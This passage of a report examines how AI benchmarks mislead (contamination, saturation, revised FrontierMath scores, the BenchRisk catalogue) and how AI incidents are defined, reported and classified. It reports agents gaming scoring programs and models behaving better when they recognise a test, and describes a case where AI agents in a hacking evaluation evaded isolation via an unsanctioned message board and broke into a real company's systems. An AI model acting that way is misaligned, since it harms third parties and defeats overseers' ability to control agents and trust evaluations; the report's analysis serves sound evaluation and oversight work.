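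| Refreshed items | Builders replace the questions regularly | Each edition needs new questions and checked keys, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so few outsiders could have noticed the errors in the rest. LiveBench, which Ulurmak and Kurban cite as a response to contamination, draws its questions from recent sources and scores answers objectively. Builders who publish their questions can include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the questions and remove them from training data, but only if they search for it.

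### Gaming the scorer and recognising a test

An agent may also satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in METR's tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an Epoch AI analysis, which found that bugs in some test environments let agents earn undeserved credit and other bugs stopped agents from finishing. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's dataset or pages that reprint it.

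An exploitable test can distort a ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Some of that change may reflect the different tasks in the new test. Testers can reduce exploitation by keeping the answers and the scorer out of the agent's reach and by reading samples of its work.

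People can game benchmarks too. Branford and Kraft cite an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, about the Llama 4 models of 2025. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

If a model recognises safety tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary use, its measured failure rate will be too low. GPT-5.2 could identify conventional tests when asked. To find out whether a model also behaves differently in them, researchers have to keep the request the same and vary either the signs that it is a test or what they tell the model about monitoring. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the results depend on the prompts and on what researchers tell the model about its training. They want researchers to report the conditions, scoring method and number of cases with every such claim.

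### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the best models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models all score about 30 percent, for example, they call the benchmark stagnated rather than saturated, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

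Their index of saturation uses the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a benchmark with n items had only √n items, so that a few very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size.

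Suppose the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth 90 percent on 900 items. Treating the 900 items as 30 gives a standard error of 7.4 points and an index of 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. Using all 900 gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an index of 0.11, which they class as low. When they checked their results using the full number of items, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with high or very high saturation therefore depends heavily on which number of items they use.

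Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and expert-curated ones less often. Private test sets seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against them. Saturation can be good news if the benchmark is valid, because it means that models can do the task.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 before and after its revision

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, or 97.6 percent, which OpenAI rounds to 98. A better model could solve only one more, and Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

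The two scores come from different tests. The first version had 50 problems, but Epoch AI later removed seven and corrected 12. The testing conditions also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), because more models were running out. In January 2026 it found that its grading program had rejected correct answers that five settings of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models gave to one problem. It also found mistakes in the statements of two problems, one of which several models had answered correctly.

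Faulty keys can't explain most of the rise. Even if right answers had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, a score of 5 percent on the original 50 would be only about 8 percent on the other 31. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents version 2 as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, but correcting a key that marks right answers wrong raises a model's score without any change in the model. For a fair comparison, testers could run the old models on version 2, or compare every model on the 31 unchanged problems under the same conditions.

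Epoch AI's next benchmark has no answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that mathematicians hadn't solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a formal language that lets a computer check the proof. No solution could leak at release because none was known, but one could leak once someone publishes a proof. The benchmark's builders can still make mistakes when they translate a problem into the formal language, and a score of zero could mean that a model is weak or that the problems are too hard for everyone.

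The organisations that declare a benchmark obsolete may have a stake in the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make OpenAI's rivals look better. OpenAI's evidence against SWE-bench Verified still deserves weight, because it includes examples that others can check and implicates OpenAI's own GPT-5.2. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

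### BenchRisk, a catalogue of ways that benchmarks mislead

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a collection of 57 ways a benchmark can lead its users to a wrong conclusion and 196 precautions against them. They began with two versions of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, then added risks and precautions as they read the documents of other benchmarks. They scored 26 benchmarks in all. Two reviewers had to agree on which precautions each benchmark's builders had taken.

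| Dimension | What the user needs to know | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the items cover the intended use | The builders define the task too broadly to cover it |
| Correctness | Whether the score is biased | A language model helps write the prompts, which may favour some models |
| Consistency | Whether chance affects the score | The scorer performs poorly on every model |
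| Intelligibility | Whether people can understand the result | The builders report scores without their uncertainty |
| Longevity | Whether the score will stay informative | Developers can run the benchmark as often as they like |

Each risk has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and its size is the two multiplied together. Precautions lower one or both numbers, and two precautions that each halve a likelihood reduce it to a quarter. For example, unlimited runs have a severity of 0.8. The builders of AILuminate, the second MLCommons benchmark, restrict runs, which lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate gets the reduction of 0.56 as points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points within each dimension and rescale the total to a range from 0, which means no reduction of risk, to 100.

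All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one dimension, and longevity was the weakest dimension for most of them. AILuminate scored 75 on longevity and the private version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles, scored 52, but no other benchmark scored above 28, and GSM8K got 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic norms, because researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Keeping the questions private doesn't fully protect a benchmark. Competitors evaluated systems on the private ARC-AGI set about 10,000 times over four years, and its makers suspect that the systems became fitted to it.

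BenchRisk can't show that a high score prevents wrong decisions, because its severities and reductions are expert estimates that nobody has compared with how often people were misled. McGregor and colleagues looked at how fast models caught up with people on seven benchmarks, but they say the sample is far too small for conclusions about longevity. When five of the researchers independently scored the bias benchmark BBQ, their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.53).

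The method may also favour the benchmarks that shaped it. AILuminate has the highest average, 74, and its builders had identified and tried to fix many of the risks on the list. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a probable bias towards the benchmarks they examined first. They also expect benchmark builders to supply the scores in future, and don't plan to ask for proof.

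BenchRisk also assesses how a benchmark was built and documented, not the answers that models give. BBQ scored 66 for correctness, one of the higher results, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning than with other measures of bias. Someone reading only the documentation would have been unlikely to notice this.

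## What counts as an AI incident

People who record AI incidents decide what to include after an event has happened, unlike benchmark builders, who choose their test items in advance. As of July 2025, no definition of "AI incident" was generally accepted, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The same event can therefore be classified as an incident in one database and a hazard in another, and not be covered by a law at all. A legal definition also determines whether a company has to report the event.

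### Five definitions, clause by clause

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated". The word "alleged" lets editors record an event from a lawsuit or news story before any court has ruled on it. An "implicated" system need not be the main cause. Atherton and McGregor use "system" broadly, to include the human operators and office routines around a model. They exclude a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if it happened through ordinary lax access controls, because no AI component exposed the data.

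The OECD's definition comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
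- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" includes financial loss

The definition covers development, so a developer that infringes copyright by training a model can cause an incident before anyone has used the model. The AIID would normally exclude such a case if AI's only role was to receive the data. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found two cases of this kind in AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. One concerned Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, and the other concerned OpenAI collecting YouTube material to train GPT-4. They write that whether either is an incident depends on the definition.

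According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden, publicly known disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has caused or could cause harm. A failure that a company keeps secret is therefore not yet an incident. The word "sudden" fits badly with slow harms, such as years of biased decisions, although their exposure may be sudden.

The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". The definition requires a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI system causes a power cut and engineers restore the supply in two hours, the OECD would count the disruption as an incident, but it wouldn't meet the EU's infrastructure clause, read literally, because it isn't "irreversible". The fundamental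 rights clause doesn't require the breach to be serious.

California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four clauses require actual harm. One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, so copying the weights without hurting anyone would not qualify under that clause. Another covers loss of control of a model with the same result. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute limits to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

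The fourth clause of California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be harmed, but deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

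These four clauses leave out some deaths. They probably don't cover Incident 1192, in which a chatbot allegedly played a part in a boy's suicide, even though a frontier developer made the chatbot's model.

| Definition | Realised or potential harm | Causal link | Severity | Who must report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Harm or near harm, either one alleged | System "implicated" | More than ordinary inconvenience | Nobody; anyone may submit a report | The record and its sources |
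| OECD incident | Realised harm; hazards are separate | System leads to harm directly or indirectly | Any, with higher tiers for serious incidents and disasters | Nobody; software collects news stories | The monitor's entries |
| AIAAIC incident | Either | Event causes or could cause harm | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Nobody; anyone may submit a report | The entry; publicity is part of the definition |
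| EU serious incident | Realised harm | System leads to harm directly or indirectly | Serious, except in the clause on rights | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No duty to publish reports |
| California critical safety incident | Realised harm, except in the clause on deception | Model or risk results in the harm | Death, injury or catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | No duty to publish individual reports |

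The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires that harm has occurred, but its monitor relies on news stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the organization does not independently verify these stories, so in practice many of the monitor's incidents are allegations.

### Near misses and hazards

The AIID counts an event as a "near harm" only if the system started a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues cite one of the database's early entries, about self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights, as a near harm.

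The OECD treats near misses as hazards. It defines a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term also covers dangers in a system's design, training or surroundings that have not yet produced any event.

The AIID's nearest equivalent is an "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports that met no criterion for an incident were accumulating in the review queue. At least nine of them concerned face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no one the system had misidentified and could not agree that its mere existence was an incident, but rejecting the reports would have lost evidence of a serious risk. The distinction follows cybersecurity, where specialists record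 a known flaw in server software separately from a leak of someone's data.

Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. The two categories don't match, because the AIID counts near misses as incidents and the OECD counts them as hazards. Suppose that in one month AI systems cause ten injuries and five near misses, and researchers find 20 dangers that have not yet led to any event. The AIID would have 15 incidents and 20 issues, and the OECD would have ten incidents and 25 hazards. The AIID's incident total would be 50 percent higher for the same events.

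Near misses are useful because they can expose a danger before anyone is hurt. Other high-risk industries monitor them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. It is difficult to decide which near misses to count. The OECD's wording leaves much to judgment, because almost any wrong answer about medicine could "plausibly" injure someone. The AIID's requirement of an outside intervention is easier to check, but it would exclude a robot whose emergency stop has saved a worker every day for a month, even though that robot also needs attention.

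The OECD uses language models to make this judgment by labeling the event and each of its news articles. The most common label among the articles determines the event's final category, which can therefore depend on how journalists describe the event. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled as hazards.

### Who must report, and by when

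The databases depend on what becomes public, but companies may also be legally required to report incidents to an authority. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market, by a deadline that depends on the harm. High-risk uses under the Act include many systems for hiring and education.

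| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

A company can't wait for proof that its AI system caused a death or infrastructure failure before reporting it. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for the reporting deadlines to apply.

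Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission had published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers prepare. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

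Separately from its high-risk rules, the EU requires providers of general-purpose models that it considers a systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to its AI Office under Article 55. A timetable listed by act legal, apparently from the voluntary code of practice for these models, adds a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

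California's law has applied since January 2026. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to another appropriate authority if the danger is imminent. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's duties and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have practical force. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents as of May 2026.

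Those reports may never reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. An authority may therefore know of a failure that no database contains. The reverse also happens, because most of the events in the databases fall under no reporting duty. (What this does to incident counts is a separate problem.)

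### Three events under five definitions

In October 2025, an AI system monitoring the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. News outlets reported that security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but that the principal, unaware of this, contacted the school's police officer. Armed police came and handcuffed the student.

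The second event began as an OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking skills in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

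An independent METR investigation published the same month found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on a company that had no part in the test. They seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked more than to steal the answers, so the benchmark's scoring rule helped cause the break-in.

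The third event is hypothetical. A researcher poses as a distressed user and a chatbot encourages self-harm, but nobody is harmed.

| Definition | Weapons detector | Hugging Face intrusion | Chatbot in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Incident | Normally excluded; possibly an issue |
| OECD | Incident | Probably an incident, as harm to property | Hazard, if real users could plausibly be harmed |
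| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident | Only if it becomes public and causes a disruption or crisis |
| EU serious incident | Perhaps, through the clause on rights, had it happened in the EU | Only if the harm to property or infrastructure was serious enough | No |
| California critical safety incident | No | Perhaps, through the clause on deception | No |

These classifications are this report's own readings of the organisations' definitions. The gun detector is the easiest case for the databases. The system is still part of the causal chain despite the principal's decision, because the police would probably not have come without the false alert. Both the AIID and the OECD count psychological harm. The event doesn't meet California's first requirement, because a camera system for spotting guns isn't a frontier model.

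The intrusion can count as an incident even though it happened during a test. The AIID excludes failures confined to testing, but the agents reached a real company's systems, and Atherton and McGregor treat actual unauthorised access as incident-level harm.

The California clause on deception is harder to apply. The agents got around a control by setting up a hidden channel when they were supposed to be isolated. It is less clear that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, or that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations may not help OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. If the event qualified and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August. The detailed public reports came out on 26 August.

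The written rule and the contents of the database may differ on the chatbot test. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. Three of the 12 full matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests. The current editorial guide dates from October 2026, so editors might not admit the same events today.

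### When repeated failures are one incident

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, but it would be odd to count each agent's activity as a separate incident. Under the AIID's guide, a coordinated operation can be a single incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and aim. An editor can also give part of the operation its own record if, for example, that part has its own victim and date.

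Separate failures of the same model are harder to count. If every misidentification at a checkpoint came to light, a record for each would overwhelm the editors, who have to write, check and classify every one. The paper that gives the checkpoint example therefore proposes the "variant", a further incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. In the paper's numbering scheme, AIID:50.2 would be a variant of incident 50.

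Suppose the same weapons detector raises false alarms at ten schools in one term, and police search a student each time.

- **AIID:** An editor could file one incident and nine variants, or ten incidents if separate records would preserve important differences between the schools.
- **OECD monitor:** The number depends on press coverage. Software groups similar stories, but articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate one, according to the OECD. A school whose case returns to the news a month later might count twice.
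- **EU law:** If the searches qualified as serious incidents, the provider could group them in one report, provided it met the deadline for the earliest. act legal describes this option for similar incidents.

So the same ten searches could appear as one entry, ten, or more than ten.

Some harms also have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and that the harm continued after the accusations because many children had been taken into care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that this could mean the day the company fixed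 the system or the day the harm stopped.

Harm to society may not involve individual cases that can be counted. The AIID has an entry on claims that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues defended including such cases, although it was unclear whether any single viewer had been harmed. The current guide is stricter and treats a statistical pattern without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident.

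Counting incident records can show a very different trend from counting harmful conversations. In their search, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. They estimated that the 2024 records described two harmful conversations and the 2025 records between 10,014 and 110,025, a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Three of the 2025 records were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these presumably account for most of the 2025 conversations. Neither rise is a good estimate of how much the harm grew, since a single company statement can add thousands of cases to one year.

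An engineer looking for defects would want one record per defect, while a regulator assessing damage needs the number of people harmed. Grouping variants under one incident serves both only if the record also includes the number of events and the number of people affected, with a range where either number is uncertain.

### One standard definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that people could compare and combine incident records. Agarwal and Nene want standard terms for incidents, harms and severity because events are hard to compare across sectors and countries without them. OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that regulators in different jurisdictions could work together from the same reference points. A single definition would also help a company that, after a serious failure, might have two days to report in one place and 15 in another, because it would not have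 to use that time to work out whether the event has a different legal status in each. Sidhu and colleagues think conflicting definitions do more damage than conflicting taxonomies because a definition determines legal obligations.

The argument for having several definitions is that they serve different purposes. A legal duty to report needs a clear trigger, and if it covered every small error, companies and authorities could be overwhelmed by reports. A database for learning should be broader, because including a near miss or an event whose cause is disputed does little harm. The risk of penalties may also discourage companies from reporting. McGregor and colleagues suggest a reporting tier that doesn't presume an incident took place, so that companies can disclose an event before it is classified.

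However, a narrow legal definition may keep an authority from noticing when small incidents add up to a serious one, because it may not receive reports of events that each fall below the reporting threshold. Perset and Aranda note that incidents can accumulate in this way, and their wording, "event, circumstance or series of events", allows for it.

There is a better case for shared terms with different thresholds. The OECD proposes roughly this, leaving each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover. If every record listed separately whether harm occurred, how the system contributed, how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, a reader could apply the AIID's definition or the EU's to the same collection. The month with ten injuries and five near misses would then look the same in both databases. This wouldn't help with small events that companies never had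 to report, because there would be no records to reclassify.

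## How taxonomies classify the harm and the cause

Once editors accept an event into a database, somebody has to label it. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies into those that classify the harm and those that classify why the incident happened. Regulators need harm labels to find out which harms are most common, while engineers who want to prevent a repeat need cause labels.

### What harm the incident did

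The AIID takes its harm labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe CSET's framework, which grew out of annotating about 100 of the database's incidents. In this framework an AI harm has four elements:

- an entity that experiences the harm, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment
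- a harm event, in which harm occurred, or a harm issue, in which it didn't occur but reasonably could have
- an AI system
- a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm

The link between an AI system and a harm is direct if the harm wouldn't have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so CSET doesn't count it as an AI harm. The fatal collision between a self-driving Uber car and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 does count, because the car's model was poor at recognising people who cross outside a marked crossing. The system doesn't have to malfunction, so deepfake pornography counts even though the software does what its user wants.

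Hoffmann and Frase let whoever uses the framework define AI. CSET's own labels for the AIID exclude statistical and rule-based formulas, so they leave out a kidney-function formula that underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of them. The case would have been included if a machine-learning model had made the same error.

Harm is tangible if an outsider can observe and verify it, as with an injury, a financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes harmful content, biased treatment, and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms. One incident can involve both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, thousands of households fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud, which CSET classes as an intangible harm.

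CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily on whether tangible harm has occurred. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A researcher who looks only at tangible harm can get more consistent data but will miss cases of discrimination that caused no measurable loss.

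CSET also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light and drives through it. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue without imminent danger, because the same fault could hurt someone later. CSET treats near misses as a kind of issue, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents, so the database and one of its own taxonomies define "issue" differently. CSET's labels for the AIID don't separate actual from potential intangible harm, because the reports often lack the necessary detail.

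The MIT AI Risk Repository began with risks instead of incidents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks that the repository's researchers extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The repository's domain taxonomy sorts these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and system failures. The record of the teenager's death after months of conversation with ChatGPT (Incident 1192) lists "human-computer interaction" as the domain and "overreliance and unsafe use" as the subdomain.

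Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with those that classify harm, but its domains mix harms, such as discrimination, with causes of harm, such as malicious use and system failures. A death could fall under malicious use, system failures or human-computer interaction, so a count by domain can't show how many incidents were fatal.

AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies, labels its more than 2,200 incidents by their impact on individuals, society, the environment and the system's provider. An extension for harms has nine categories and 69 sub-categories, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. Having so many sub-categories lets a coder be specific, but each would contain only about 32 incidents on average if every incident had one sub-category.

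These labels don't show how severe a harm is, since "physical harm" covers both a scraped knee and a death. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* therefore adds a severity score from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The repository's AI Incident Tracker, which relabels incidents from the AIID, uses ten types of harm adapted from CSET's. It also uses measurable criteria to make the scores more objective.

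The scores are ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2, and an average of 3 could describe two moderate incidents or a trivial one and a catastrophic one. Measurable criteria can separate a small financial loss from a large one, but comparing different types of harm is harder because someone has to decide how much lost money is as bad as a broken arm or a wrongful arrest.

Severity also differs from spread, the number of people affected. A billing error that takes a dollar from each of a million customers is serious because of its spread, while one that causes a single family to lose its home is serious because of its severity. In 2023 Hoffmann and Frase planned to add both dimensions to CSET's framework, and noted that researchers were still working on measures for intangible harm.

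### Why it happened

The AIID's labels for technical causes come from a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, demonstrate it on the case of the man whom police arrested after Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them". An annotator works in four steps:

1. Read the system's goal from the news reports. Here it is translation.
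2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. Use the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge to infer the methods. A report mentions that Facebook had moved to neural networks, so "neural network" is one label.
4. Infer the technical causes of the failure in the same way. A report says that Arabic has many dialects, which suggests "limited training data". Another label is "distributional bias", a skew in the data from which the model learned.

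The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is less certain but still likely. They also link the label to the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning, so that others can check it.

Pittaras and McGregor report results for the first 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time. Experts in machine learning and AI safety gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes of failure. They marked 49 percent of the labels as known and 51 percent as potential. Goals are nearly always clear from the reports, and if the experts marked all of them as known, they marked only about 39 percent of the method and cause labels as known.

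Using earlier incidents could also spread mistakes. If the first annotator to label a translation error wrongly guesses that the cause was limited training data, later annotators will see that guess when they label similar incidents. Ten labels based on that one guess might look like a pattern. Readers can tell from the word "potential" that each label is uncertain, but not that the labels depend on each other.

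GMF also covers only technical causes, so it has no label for police officers not asking an Arabic speaker what the post meant. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, including human factors.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has a much simpler taxonomy of causes, with three questions.

| Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what caused the harm? | Human; AI; other |
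| Intent: was the outcome intended? | Intentional; unintentional; other |
| Timing: when did it arise? | Before deployment; after deployment; other |

A coder can usually answer these questions from a news story, which makes the taxonomy practical for large databases. But the 27 possible combinations of answers give little detail about what went wrong. Incident 1192 is labeled "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment", and the same labels would fit the mistranslated greeting. An engineer couldn't use them to distinguish a chatbot that responded badly to a suicidal teenager from a translation model trained on too little Arabic text.

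### The weapons detector, label by label

The false alarm at the Maryland high school, where police handcuffed a student over a bag of crisps, shows how the schemes differ. The labels below come from applying each scheme's definitions to the reported facts, not from a database.

| Scheme | Field | Label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Entity | The student, an identifiable person |
| CSET | AI system and direct link | Both present; the police would probably not have come without the alert |
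| CSET | Tangible harm | No reported injury, so no harm event; an issue or near miss, because armed police could have hurt him |
| CSET | Intangible harm | Harm to civil liberties |
| CSET | Autonomy | Human in the loop: the system gives a cue and people decide what to do |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Domain | System failures, or human-computer interaction |
| AIAAIC | Impact | On an individual; perhaps also on the provider |
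| MIT severity scale | Score from 1 to 5 | Low for physical harm, higher for rights |
| GMF | Goal | Detecting weapons (known) |
| GMF | Method | Image recognition (known); neural network (potential) |
| GMF | Cause of failure | Limited training data (potential) |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity | AI, or human |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Intent | Unintentional |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Timing | After deployment |

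The student was detained in handcuffs but had no reported injury, so a researcher who searched the AIID for tangible harm events using CSET's labels wouldn't find this case. Any injury counts under those labels, even scraped skin, so a scratch from the handcuffs would make the case a tangible harm event.

Classing a detention as intangible is also odd. Witnesses can see handcuffs, and police records can confirm the detention afterwards, which fits CSET's description of tangible harm. People can't directly observe whether the detention violated the student's rights, so a record with separate fields for the detention and the legal judgement would be clearer. CSET's framework also allows for psychological harm, but its labels for the AIID don't yet include that category, so a coder would have nowhere to enter the student's fear.

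The incident's severity score depends on the type of harm. The incident would rank near the bottom by physical harm, but higher by its maximum score across all ten types. Both methods are valid, but a published ranking needs to state which one it uses.

The schemes differ more seriously on the cause. GMF focuses on the model, which mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. It has no label for the failure to tell the principal that the alert had been cancelled, because that was a fault in the school's procedure. In the MIT causal taxonomy, the entity could be the AI that raised the alert or the human who acted on it after colleagues had cancelled it. The choice of domain also depends on whether the cause is taken to be the model ("system failures") or the people using it ("human-computer interaction").

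Staff at the school reviewed the alert and correctly dismissed it, so it would be wrong to record a missing human check. The problem was that the result of the review didn't reach everyone who needed it, and adding another reviewer wouldn't fix that. A better model would reduce false alarms at every school that uses it, while better communication would limit the damage from those that remain. To support both remedies, the record has to list the events in order: a false detection, a correct cancellation, a failure to pass on the cancellation, and a call to the police.

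### When people dispute the entity or the intent

Assigning the entity is hardest when a person was supposed to supervise the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the death of a Tesla driver whose car drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

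One coder could choose "human" as the entity because the driver ignored 13 warnings, while another could choose "AI" because the system drove into the lorry. Wang and colleagues instead point to the preceding months of uneventful use, during which the driver learned to rely on the system. If neither the driver nor the software alone is the entity, the only remaining label is "other", which doesn't show that both were involved.

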